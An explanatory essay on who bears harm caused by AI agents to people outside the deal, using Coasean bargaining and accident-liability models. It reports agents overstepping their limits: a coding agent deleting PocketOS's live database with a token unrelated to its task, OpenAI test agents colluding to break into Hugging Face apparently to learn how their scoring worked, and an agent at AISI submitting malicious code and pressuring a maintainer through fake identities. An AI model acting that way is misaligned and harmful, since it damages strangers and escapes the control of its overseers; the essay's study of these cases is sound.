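# Harm from AI agents to people who never agreed to their use

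## Who are the third parties, and why does their consent matter?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with little or no human approval of each one. It may send messages, change records or spend money. Businesses use agents to answer customers, order supplies and keep calendars. Agents also make errors, some of which harm people who had no say in whether the business used an agent. Accident law, contract and insurance deal with who bears these losses and whether the business has enough reason to prevent them. Economists worked out much of the reasoning on these questions decades before AI agents were sold.

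In a hypothetical case, a medical clinic uses an agent to run its appointment book. One evening a patient texts to cancel, and the agent deletes the booking of a different patient with the same surname. The second patient is a self-employed lorry driver who needs the appointment, a medical examination, to keep her licence. She learns of the mistake only when she arrives at the reception desk. Her licence lapses for a week, and a grocer who was expecting her delivery has half-empty shelves. Meanwhile, the agent tries to rebook her by calling a number she gave up years ago. It now belongs to a man who has never heard of the clinic, and his phone rings thirty times that night.

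The clinic bought the agent from an agent vendor, a company that sells booking agents to medical practices. The vendor built it on an AI model and buys access to that model from a model provider. The clinic is the deploying firm, the business that uses the agent. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish suppliers that run agents on their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from suppliers that adapt other companies' models to a particular use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all rely on three families of models.

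The provider, the vendor and the clinic were linked by a chain of contracts, and each could read the terms, test the product or refuse the deal. The driver, the grocer and the man with the phone had no chance to do any of these things.

### Three groups of people

The driver represents the uninformed customers. She has a contract with the clinic, but the clinic never told her that an agent keeps the book. The grocer is a customer's customer. He deals with the driver, who deals with the clinic, and he may not know that the clinic exists. The man with the phone is a stranger who has no dealings with any of them.

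Lawyers usually reserve the term "third party" for people outside the contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses it for a stranger to the contract whose harm the common law (law developed by judges case by case) will remedy, "if at all". In that sense, the grocer and the man with the phone are third parties and the driver is not. Here the term means anyone harmed who took no part in the decision to use the agent, which includes all three. The wider sense suits a question about incentives because the driver agreed to a price and terms without knowing about the risk, so the price and terms don't reflect it.

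The lawyers' distinction still matters because, of the three, only the driver can sue on her contract. She can also switch to another firm, which is why economists analyse accidents to a firm's own customers separately from accidents to strangers.

### What consent would have given them

Suppose the clinic had told the driver about the agent when she booked. She could have refused and found a clinic with a human receptionist. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues for disclosure because a person who knows about the agent can judge correctly whether to accept a transaction or turn it down. She could also have stayed and asked for a lower price, since the agent presumably saves the clinic some wages, or asked the clinic to promise her a week's earnings if it lost her booking. Or she could have made a two-minute call the day before to confirm. That call may be the easiest safeguard in this case,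 but only she could have made it, and she had no reason to because she didn't know about the agent.

The agent may well be better than a receptionist, but the driver's consent would still matter, because she knows how much a missed appointment would hurt her and the clinic does not. A retired patient would lose only a bus fare. A clinic that asks nobody will treat both patients alike, so it will protect the driver too little or the retired patient too much.

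If the clinic mentions its agent on the twelfth page of its terms and the driver ticks a box to accept them, the clinic gets her formal agreement, but she gets none of the opportunities just described. Her consent also doesn't extend to anyone else. Even if she had agreed to everything, the grocer would still have had no delivery. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel, and argue that the consent of whoever delegated the task cannot settle whether such an act was legitimate. They point out that the person who grants permission is often not the person who needs a remedy.

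### Externalities, and when people can bargain them away

When one party's decision harms someone else, as with factory smoke, economists call the harm an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents: an agent's order or message affects people who had no part in the delegation, so the business that delegated has little reason of its own to prevent the damage.

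Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that a factory's owner and the people harmed by its smoke could sometimes settle the matter themselves, whatever the law said about who must pay. Economists had long thought the obvious remedy was to make the factory pay for the damage, tax its smoke, or move it.

His example is a cattle-raiser next to a farmer, with no fence between them. One steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, two destroy 3 tons and three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1. If the cattle-raiser must pay for the damage, a third steer adds $3 to his yearly costs, and he keeps it only if it brings in enough to cover that and his other expenses. If he owes nothing, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to give up the third steer, so keeping it still costs him $3 in money he turns down. The herd ends up the same size under either rule. Only the distribution of wealth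 differs, with the farmer better off when the cattle-raiser must pay for the damage.

Economists now call this result the Coase theorem. It assumes that bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase himself called very unrealistic. *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* (2024), a history of the theorem's origins, explains that the law begins to affect how people use resources when this assumption fails. Anyone who wants to strike a bargain has to find out whom to deal with, tell them so, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that the other side keeps to it. In *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, Coase (1988) adopted the economist Carl Dahlman's shorter list of these costs: search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement.

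These costs add up quickly for the clinic's patients. Suppose a human check on every cancellation would cost the clinic $2,000 a year and save its 1,000 patients $5,000 in lost pay and wasted journeys. If the clinic had to compensate patients for their losses, it would pay for the check. If it owed them nothing, the patients could together offer it $3,000 to run the check, and both sides would gain. But each patient stands to lose only $5 a year on average. Finding out that there is an agent, tracking down the other patients and agreeing on shares would cost any one of them far more than that, and each would do better to let the others pay. Those who did pay would also have trouble telling whether the clinic was really running the check, since Darapaneni and colleagues note that outsiders generally cannot observe how well a business controls its agent. So nobody makes the offer, and the clinic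 goes without the check.

The search alone is hopeless for the grocer, because he would have to know that his driver's licence depends on a medical exam, which clinic performs it, and what software that clinic uses. Nobody could have identified the man on the phone before it rang, so the clinic had no one to bargain with.

Coase thought direct regulation was most likely to help where the harm reaches many people, as smoke does, but he warned that regulation has its own costs and that it is sometimes best to leave a harm alone. He also insisted that protecting one party from harm hurts the other, as sparing the farmer hurts the cattle-raiser. Likewise, if the clinic gave up its agent, patients who like to book at midnight would lose a convenience. Some harm to outsiders is therefore worth tolerating, but the clinic should take it into account when deciding how careful to be.

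Agents might make bargaining cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. The driver's agent might ask the clinic's agent about its error rate and settle on compensation within seconds. This could help people who already know there is a deal to be made, who are mostly customers. It does little for the man with the phone, because the cost of negotiating was not his problem. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that where agents create externalities, adopting them can be sensible for each user and still lead to a poor result for the market as a whole.

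### Why agents make an old problem worse

An AI agent can repeat a human error much faster than a person would. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent with authority to reorder supplies. Inconspicuous text on a seller's web page tells the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. They say a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order. A clerk could also repeat the mistake for weeks, but colleagues would have more chances to notice. The rival seller is a third party who lost forty sales and has no idea that anything happened.

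The same error can occur across many businesses as well as repeatedly within one. If thousands of clinics run agents on the same underlying model, a fault in how that model reads cancellations can cause mistakes in all of their appointment books in the same week.

The other change is that the people affected often cannot see the agent, or cannot tell whose it is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it, so even a large and well-advised victim falls at the first of Coase's hurdles. For individuals the difficulty is more ordinary. Someone who receives an email from an agent may have no idea that AI is involved, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes, and the firm for its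 part may struggle to identify everyone its agent has touched. Among the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, most do not by default disclose to users or outsiders that they are AI. (When the law requires such notice is a separate matter.)

Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents to see what the public can learn about the controls around agents. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance material. Forty clearly described the tools through which the agent acts, and 30 clearly described its effects on third parties. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair what the agent had done. One clearly described a way for an affected person to challenge it, but this was a general work on designing AI that people can contest and did not cover a running agent. These counts cannot show how many agents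 lack such controls, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, one person did most of the coding of the documents, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not publish. The counts do suggest that builders have paid more attention to what agents can do than to ways of undoing or challenging it. *AI Agents and the Law* found a similar imbalance in work on aligning AI models with human values, which had concentrated on the provider and the user and had largely left out third parties.

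### Who pays afterwards

Where people cannot bargain beforehand, what remains is payment after the event, and four terms recur in any discussion of it.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out what a claimant must show in the United Kingdom: that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused harm and loss. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which is hard to show when an agent may take hundreds of decisions after a single instruction.

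Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, though the claimant must still prove that the defendant caused the harm. Coase's cattle-raiser was under a rule of this kind when he had to pay for every ton of crops his steers trampled.

An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover specified losses another party suffers or legal claims it faces. For instance, the agent vendor might promise to reimburse the clinic if patients sue over lost bookings.

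Liability insurance covers what the policyholder legally owes to others, up to a limit, in return for a premium. The insurer pays only if the policyholder is legally liable.

Indemnities and liability insurance both shift the cost of compensation from one company to another after someone has established that compensation is owed. Darapaneni and colleagues make this point about contracts in the AI supply chain, which divide losses between the deploying firm and the provider but do nothing for the person harmed. If the driver has no claim that would succeed, neither the vendor's indemnity nor the clinic's insurance helps her, and she bears the loss herself.

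Besides these losses to others, the clinic has losses of its own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two, as insurers do. A first-party loss is damage to the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation. Liability arises when the policyholder's agent harms a business partner, a customer or a member of the public, who then sues. The clinic's first-party loss is an empty appointment slot and the morning its receptionist spent apologising.

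The clinic bears that loss in full, whatever the law says, and this gives its patients some protection, since a check that prevents empty slots also prevents lost bookings. But if someone on the waiting list takes the driver's slot, the clinic loses almost nothing, while the driver still loses her week. The clinic will take her loss into account only to the extent that it expects to pay for it, through damages or lost business.

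## What harm has reached people outside the deal?

The real case closest to the clinic's lost booking happened at PocketOS, a small company that sells car rental businesses software for tracking reservations, payments and vehicles. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored beside it. When people came to collect their cars the next morning, rental staff could find no record of these customers.

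PocketOS deployed Cursor, an agent from the vendor Anysphere that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, which rents out servers and storage, hosted the database. The rental businesses had a contract with PocketOS but no say in whether it used an agent, which puts them in the position of the clinic's driver. The renters were one step further removed, like the grocer.

### The PocketOS deletion

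Most of this account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the following day. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when a credential did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and, according to Crane, did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live data and the routine backups, and the newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

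Crane restored that copy, which let the rental businesses operate, but it lacked three months of reservations and new customers. He spent Saturday helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Some customers who had signed up recently were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected fixing this to take weeks.

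Press reports generally give the length of the outage as 30 hours. That was how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post, and the missing data had still not come back. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from him dated Monday 27 April. The rental businesses therefore worked without their recent records for roughly two to three days, over a weekend. (Some reports also date the deletion itself to the 25th, which is when Crane published his post.)

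Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full. It keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of disaster. Abdelwahab explained in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he contacted Crane. If so, the rental businesses spent most of that weekend waiting for someone at Railway to confirm that their data still existed.

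In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer that a deletion made with the same command on 13 April was immediate and permanent. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, which may partly explain Crane's better outcome.

Railway has confirmed that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a live volume on Railway's servers, and that the deletion ran immediately. Crane is the only source for what happened at the rental desks. ABC News and the Guardian both covered the case on 29 April, but the ABC report quotes only Crane and Railway, not a rental business or a renter. Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation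 whether or not it is correct.

### Whose fault was it?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that neither Cursor's advertised protections against destructive actions nor his own project instructions forbidding them had stopped the agent. He thought Railway's failings were arguably worse because they affected every customer: a single command could delete live data, backups were stored in the same place as the data, and every token gave full access. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later and said that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

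Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions, which places the mistake on PocketOS's side. Abdelwahab also disputed Crane's claim about tokens. He wrote that narrower ones existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to choose. He also acknowledged that customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through the website, while a deletion by direct command took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to direct commands. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware, reporting after the recovery, had seen no statement from either.

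The undisputed facts don't favour anyone much. PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. A narrower token, a human approval step in Cursor or a delay at Railway would probably have prevented the loss, and none of these is expensive. The rental businesses could not have put any of them in place. Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day, and his customers' customers again have no say in that decision.

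### Strangers

Two incidents in July 2026 harmed or threatened people who had nothing to do with the agents' work. Both happened during tests of advanced models with some protections turned off, so they are better evidence of what agents can do to strangers than of what a typical business agent is likely to do.

In the second week of July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI's premises with a colleague from another research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem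 to have been searching Hugging Face for clues about how the test's automatic scoring worked.

METR's investigators studied the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week, but did not assess the damage. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable. The main source on the damage is the victim's own account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the break-in had affected customers' or partners' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It also advised its users, who were even further removed from OpenAI's test,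 to replace their own access tokens.

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, but its first attempts to analyse the log with commercial AI models failed because the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to run a freely available model on its own machines instead, which a smaller victim would have struggled to do.

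By late July Hugging Face knew that the agents were OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI to publish the records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million in computing power, rather than cash, so that the Hugging Face community could build better defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The $100 million was the price of the proposed project and does not measure what the break-in cost Hugging Face. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that Delangue did not intend to go to court.

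At the end of September, a non-profit filed the first lawsuit specifically about the Hugging Face break-in. Its stated loss was the staff time it had diverted to the incident (Gil, 2026, *OpenAI Faces First Lawsuit Over Rogue AI Agents That Hacked Hugging Face*). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

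More is known about OpenAI's own losses. Its staff said in August that they had used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, experts consulted by Forlini (2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken the capacity from its existing research budget and spent nothing extra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lost time. These losses give OpenAI a reason to prevent a repeat, but they cover none of Hugging Face's cost of rebuilding machines.

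Much less is known about the other victims. OpenAI said the incident involved four accounts on four services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). When asked in Washington on 29 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said there could be more.

The other July incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had switched off the models' usual filters to measure what they could do. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. Staff soon found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the institute's statement that the agent had created fake identities online and used them to pressure the project's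 maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, which could otherwise have reached everyone who installed the software. AISI stopped the related evaluations and said that it knew of no real-world harm.

In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws wider lessons about how models behave and how people oversee them.

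### What was lost, and who paid

| Who was affected | Position | Loss | Could it be undone? | Did anyone compensate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car rental businesses | PocketOS's customers | Recent records for two to three days; a weekend of manual work | The data came back, the working time did not | No known payment |
| Renters | Customers' customers | Arrived to find no booking on record | No | No known payment |
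| Hugging Face | Stranger | Intruder reached internal data and credentials; cost of the clean-up | Credentials replaced, but the access to data cannot be reversed | OpenAI had agreed to nothing by 27 July |
| Holders of four accounts on other services | Strangers | Unauthorised use of their accounts | Unclear | No known payment |
| Open-source maintainer | Stranger | Time spent on the malicious code; pressure from fake identities | The code never went in | No known payment |

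The people in the table lost time, records, privacy and business, but none suffered a physical injury. Such losses are easy to overlook because a restored database looks like a full recovery. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents. Its AI-written entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) overstates the data loss, calling it "significant". Railway got the data back, so the lasting loss was the time lost that weekend.

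In all three incidents, the outsiders did much of the work to limit the damage. Rental staff reconstructed bookings by hand, Hugging Face detected the intruder with its own monitoring, and a maintainer read a proposed change carefully enough to reject it. This labour doesn't appear in the accounts of the organisations that ran the agents, so the agents look cheaper to run than they are.

Outsiders have occasionally recovered money from companies whose AI misinformed people. A passenger did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, and a solar company had to sue for it in *Wolf River Electric v. Google*. Both cases concerned false statements by AI systems, whereas the agents at PocketOS, OpenAI and AISI took actions.

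### How often does this happen?

Nobody has a reliable count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log such cases systematically. Anthropic found three cases when it searched its records after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Forlini. It is concerning that these cases turned up only when somebody looked for them.

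Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, or about one in twelve, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Because the task was hacking, the rate is presumably far lower for an agent that books medical appointments.

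For AI use in general, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI agents, estimates that incidents grew by about 100 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year. It concludes that incidents per use fell by about 80 per cent over that period.

The figures are consistent if the fall covers the whole two years. Each year, growth of 100 per cent doubles the number of incidents, and growth of 350 per cent multiplies usage by 4.5. After two years there are 4 times as many incidents and about 20 times as much usage, so incidents per use have fallen by about 80 per cent. The fall in a single year would be about 56 per cent.

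The same figures also mean that the number of incidents quadrupled. A business deciding whether to use an agent will care most about the risk per use, but the total matters more to the man whose phone rang all night, because he is exposed to everybody's agents and gets no benefit from most of them. Neither number is adjusted for the mistakes that human staff would have made in the agents' place.

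The 80 per cent estimate is only as reliable as the incident count and the usage figure behind it. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. If the share that gets reported halved over the two years, perhaps because journalists tired of the subject, the true fall would be about 60 per cent. The share would have to drop to a fifth of its old level for there to have been no fall. Growing public interest in AI could equally have pushed the share up, in which case the true fall was steeper. Usage is also hard to measure, because a single question to a chatbot and an hour of unsupervised work by an agent might each count as one use. If usage grew by 250 per cent a year instead of 350, the fall would be 67 per cent. It therefore seems safer to conclude that the rate fell than that it fell by 80 per cent. The estimate also doesn't show whether the average incident became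 more serious, and because agents were still uncommon in 2023, the early figures must mostly describe other kinds of AI.

### Why small losses go unrecorded

Incident databases depend largely on published reports, so they generally leave out losses that nobody writes about. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, based its PocketOS entry on three such reports, according to its *Cursor* page.

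A case can be published only after someone notices the loss, traces it to a firm, finds out that the firm was using an agent, and tells somebody who thinks it worth publishing. The three people harmed by the clinic would probably not complete all four steps. The driver would blame the receptionist, the grocer would blame the driver, and the man with the phone would suspect a scam and block the number. If, to invent a figure, one victim in five got past each step, the databases would hold one case in 625.

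Disclosure would help with the third step, but most of the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues do not identify themselves as AI by default. Even an institution can miss what has happened. The Philadelphia police marked a false tip from a Claude model as spam, and Anthropic detected and reported the tip two months later.

Firms that run agents can tell much more easily than outsiders when one has gone wrong, so the records lean towards the firms' own losses. Even these firms may report a failure only to their supplier. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo said that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted a disk holding about 400 megabytes of database backups. The user later marked the matter as solved, and the thread shows no replies. If the user's customers lost anything, they would have had no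 reason to look there for the explanation.

Customers sometimes work out for themselves that AI caused a problem. The AI Incident Database also lists a case from April 2025 in which Anysphere's support bot invented a login policy for Cursor and users cancelled their subscriptions. Being programmers probably helped them identify the cause. Car renters are less likely to ask what software caused a missing booking. Crane did not say how many renters arrived that Saturday to find no booking, and the database counts them all, together with PocketOS and the rental businesses, as one incident.

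## Do firms spend too little on safeguards?

PocketOS could have avoided most of the damage that weekend by keeping a recent copy of its database somewhere else, which costs little. Firms often overlook such precautions, and they usually suffer for it themselves. Economists worry more about firms that skip precautions because other people will bear most of the harm. Their standard model of accidents predicts when firms will do this and how much they will underspend on safeguards.

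### The accident model

Suppose a firm spends an amount x each year on safeguards such as testing, narrow permissions and human approval. The chance of an accident that year is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm H to other people. The average yearly cost to everyone together is

x + p(x)H

and the best x for society is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. Some risk usually remains at that point, because preventing the last few accidents would cost more than the harm they do.

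A firm that expects to pay only a share s of the harm does a different sum. It chooses x to minimise

x + s·p(x)H

If s is 1, the two sums are the same, and even a firm that cares only about profit takes the right amount of care. If s is less than 1, that firm spends too little on safeguards.

Courts make a similar comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose and sank had been careless to leave it unattended. Hand said the answer depended on whether the burden of the precaution was smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In the model, the same test applies to each additional dollar, so the firm should keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

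### A worked example

In this invented example, a chain of clinics uses one booking agent at all its sites, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars. A serious failure, such as the loss of a week's bookings, causes H = 5,000 of harm to patients and the people who depend on them. Without safeguards, the chance of such a failure is 20 per cent a year. Each 100 spent on safeguards removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk, so the yearly chance of failure after spending x is p(x) = 0.2·exp(−x/100).

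Expected harm is then 1,000·exp(−x/100) a year, and spending one more unit prevents about 10·exp(−x/100) of it. The extra unit prevents one unit of harm when x = 100·ln(10), or about 230. At that point the risk is 2 per cent, the expected harm is 100 and the total cost is 330.

The chain gains only s times the harm it prevents, so it stops spending on safeguards at x = 100·ln(10s). This is 100·ln(1/s) less than the 100·ln(10) it would spend if it gained the full value of the harm it prevents.

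| Share of the harm the chain expects to pay (s) | Spending on safeguards | Yearly risk of an accident | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 2% | 330 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 4% | 361 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 10% | 569 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 20% | 1,000 |

At s = 0.2 the chain spends 69 on safeguards, which is 161 short of 230. The shortfall saves the chain 81 a year after it has paid its share of the harm, but adds 320 to the harm that nobody compensates. Below s = 0.1 the chain spends nothing, because even the first dollar on safeguards would save it less than a dollar.

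When s falls from 1 to 0.5, total cost rises by only 31, because the safeguards that the chain drops first were barely worth having. The fall from 0.5 to 0.2 adds another 208. Total cost is therefore nearly as low under a legal system that makes firms pay for most of the harm as under one that makes them pay for all of it, but it is much higher when firms pay for very little.

This calculation applies to strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes the care a court would require owes nothing. The chain can then spend 230 on full care, or spend 69 and expect to pay out another 100. It still chooses 69, because the total of 169 is less than 230. With these figures, full care becomes cheaper once s is above about 0.37, and the chain's spending then jumps straight to 230. So negligence can produce full care even when careless firms pay well under the full harm, if courts know what the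 right care is and can tell whether the firm took it.

### How carefully to use an agent, and how much

Steven Shavell, an economist of accident law, distinguishes the care level, which is how carefully someone does something risky, from the activity level, which is how much of it they do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses driving as an example, contrasting the caution a driver takes on each mile with the number of miles driven. For an AI agent, the activity level is the number of tasks the firm gives it.

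A low s distorts both. Suppose the booking agent saves the clinic chain 300 a year in wages. At s = 0.2 the agent costs the chain 169 in safeguards and expected payments, so the chain gains 131 by using it. But the full cost, including the harm the chain doesn't pay for, is 569, so everyone together loses 269.

Negligence rules are better at getting firms to take care than at getting them to weigh whether to use an agent at all. Herbosch (2025) explains in *Liability for AI Agents* that once the injurer has met the standard of care, the victim bears any remaining harm. A chain that spends 230 and owes nothing is 70 better off with the agent, but its patients bear an expected 100 of harm, so using the agent produces a net loss of 30. Under strict liability with s = 1, the chain would have to pay for that expected harm and would keep its receptionists instead.

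Receptionists lose bookings too. If they would have caused expected harm of 300 a year, the agent is worth having even at the lower level of spending. Herbosch adds that outperforming human staff is no reason to stop improving an agent. In the example, raising the spending from 69 to 230 is worth 239 a year, however much harm the receptionists would have caused.

### Why the share may be small

The share s is the product of several fractions. Someone has to trace the harm to the firm and make a claim, the law has to allow the claim, and the firm has to have the money to pay. If victims trace and claim half of the harm, the law allows half of what they claim, and the firm can pay 80 per cent of what it owes, s is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. No one knows the real fractions. Multiplying them is also a simplification, since a firm that faces fewer successful claims is more likely to be able to pay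 them all.

In the worked example, untraced harm accounts for 69 of the shortfall of 161, the limits of the law for another 69, and lack of money for 22. A reform can therefore do a lot of good by fixing only one of the three fractions. If victims traced and claimed all of the harm, s would double to 0.4, the chain would spend 139, and the total cost would fall from 569 to 389.

The cases of the driver, the grocer and the man with the phone show why attempts to trace harm fail so often. The share of the harm that the law makes a firm pay for depends on rules about lost money and on contract terms that cap liability. A separate body of research covers the remaining fraction, the firm's ability to pay.

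A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. It can't lose more than those assets, so harm beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful. Trout points out that this matters for wealthy firms only in a catastrophe. A start-up can reach its limit with much less harm. If an agent vendor with assets of $500,000 causes $5 million of harm, it can pay at most a tenth of that, even if every victim sues and wins. With the risk curve above, the vendor would spend nothing on safeguards.

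Trout finds strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental harm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), for example, studied hazards that show up only after many years and found that firms tended to move hazardous work into small companies, where a successful claimant would find little to collect. Another study, by Boomhower (2019), concerns oil and gas drillers. These studies cover older industries with long-delayed harms, whereas a booking deleted by an agent is noticed within days. But firms could easily move their agents into small companies too, because a company that owns nothing except a software licence can run one.

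Beard (1990) showed that having few assets can also encourage care. A firm bankrupted by an accident loses everything it still has, so its victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on safeguards. In effect, they pay for part of the safeguards. In the example, a firm with assets of 1,000 whose victims all sue and win would pay a fifth of the harm, so the simple model predicts that it spends 69 on safeguards. With Beard's effect included, it spends about 72. The increase is small because the victims bear part of the expense only if an accident happens, which at this level of spending is about one year in ten. Trout notes that the effect applies only to safeguards that make an accident less likely, not to those, such as backups, that make one less harmful.

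The prospect of losing future profits also gives a firm's owners a reason to avoid ruin. Evans and Gilpatric (2017), whose model Trout describes, found that how much care the firm takes depends on what is most likely to ruin it. If the main threat is a lawsuit, the firm may take more care than society needs. If the main threat is a lack of sales, the firm cuts safeguards to save cash and takes less care than its small assets alone would predict. Many agent vendors are young companies spending investors' money to win customers, so the second case seems more likely for them.

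### Customers and outsiders

Harm can cost a firm money through lost customers as well as lawsuits. Trout's accident matrix sorts accidents partly by whether customers are likely to leave. It separates harm to a firm's customers ("product accidents") from harm to everyone else ("non-product accidents"), and small, frequent harms from large, rare ones. The examples below are Trout's.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
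|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows an AI model's faulty advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare, above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a widely used system and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

Customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product or buy from someone else, so the firm loses money even if nobody sues. Outsiders can't put this pressure on a firm because they don't buy from it. A law that makes firms pay for harm therefore matters more for outsiders, and Trout finds that its effect on customers' safety is often small or unclear. The bottom right-hand example looked far-fetched until the Hugging Face break-in, though the known losses from that break-in are far below $100 million.

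This argument depends on customers being able to judge the risk. According to the research that Trout reviews, the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further the firm's care tends to fall below the right level. A good reputation can partly make up for what customers cannot see, but less so as competition increases. The clinic's driver is grouped with the customers but never knew about the agent, and so gets little protection from being in that group.

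Herbosch similarly separates people by whether they chose to rely on the agent. A business that chooses an agent can compare products and monitor the one it buys. If businesses knew all the risks, competition among developers might be enough to make agents safe, but even the developers cannot fully predict how an agent will behave. A patient whose doctor uses an AI tool without telling her, or a cyclist hit by a self-driving car, did not make that choice. Herbosch argues that leaving the loss with them achieves nothing, because they cannot avoid a system they don't know about.

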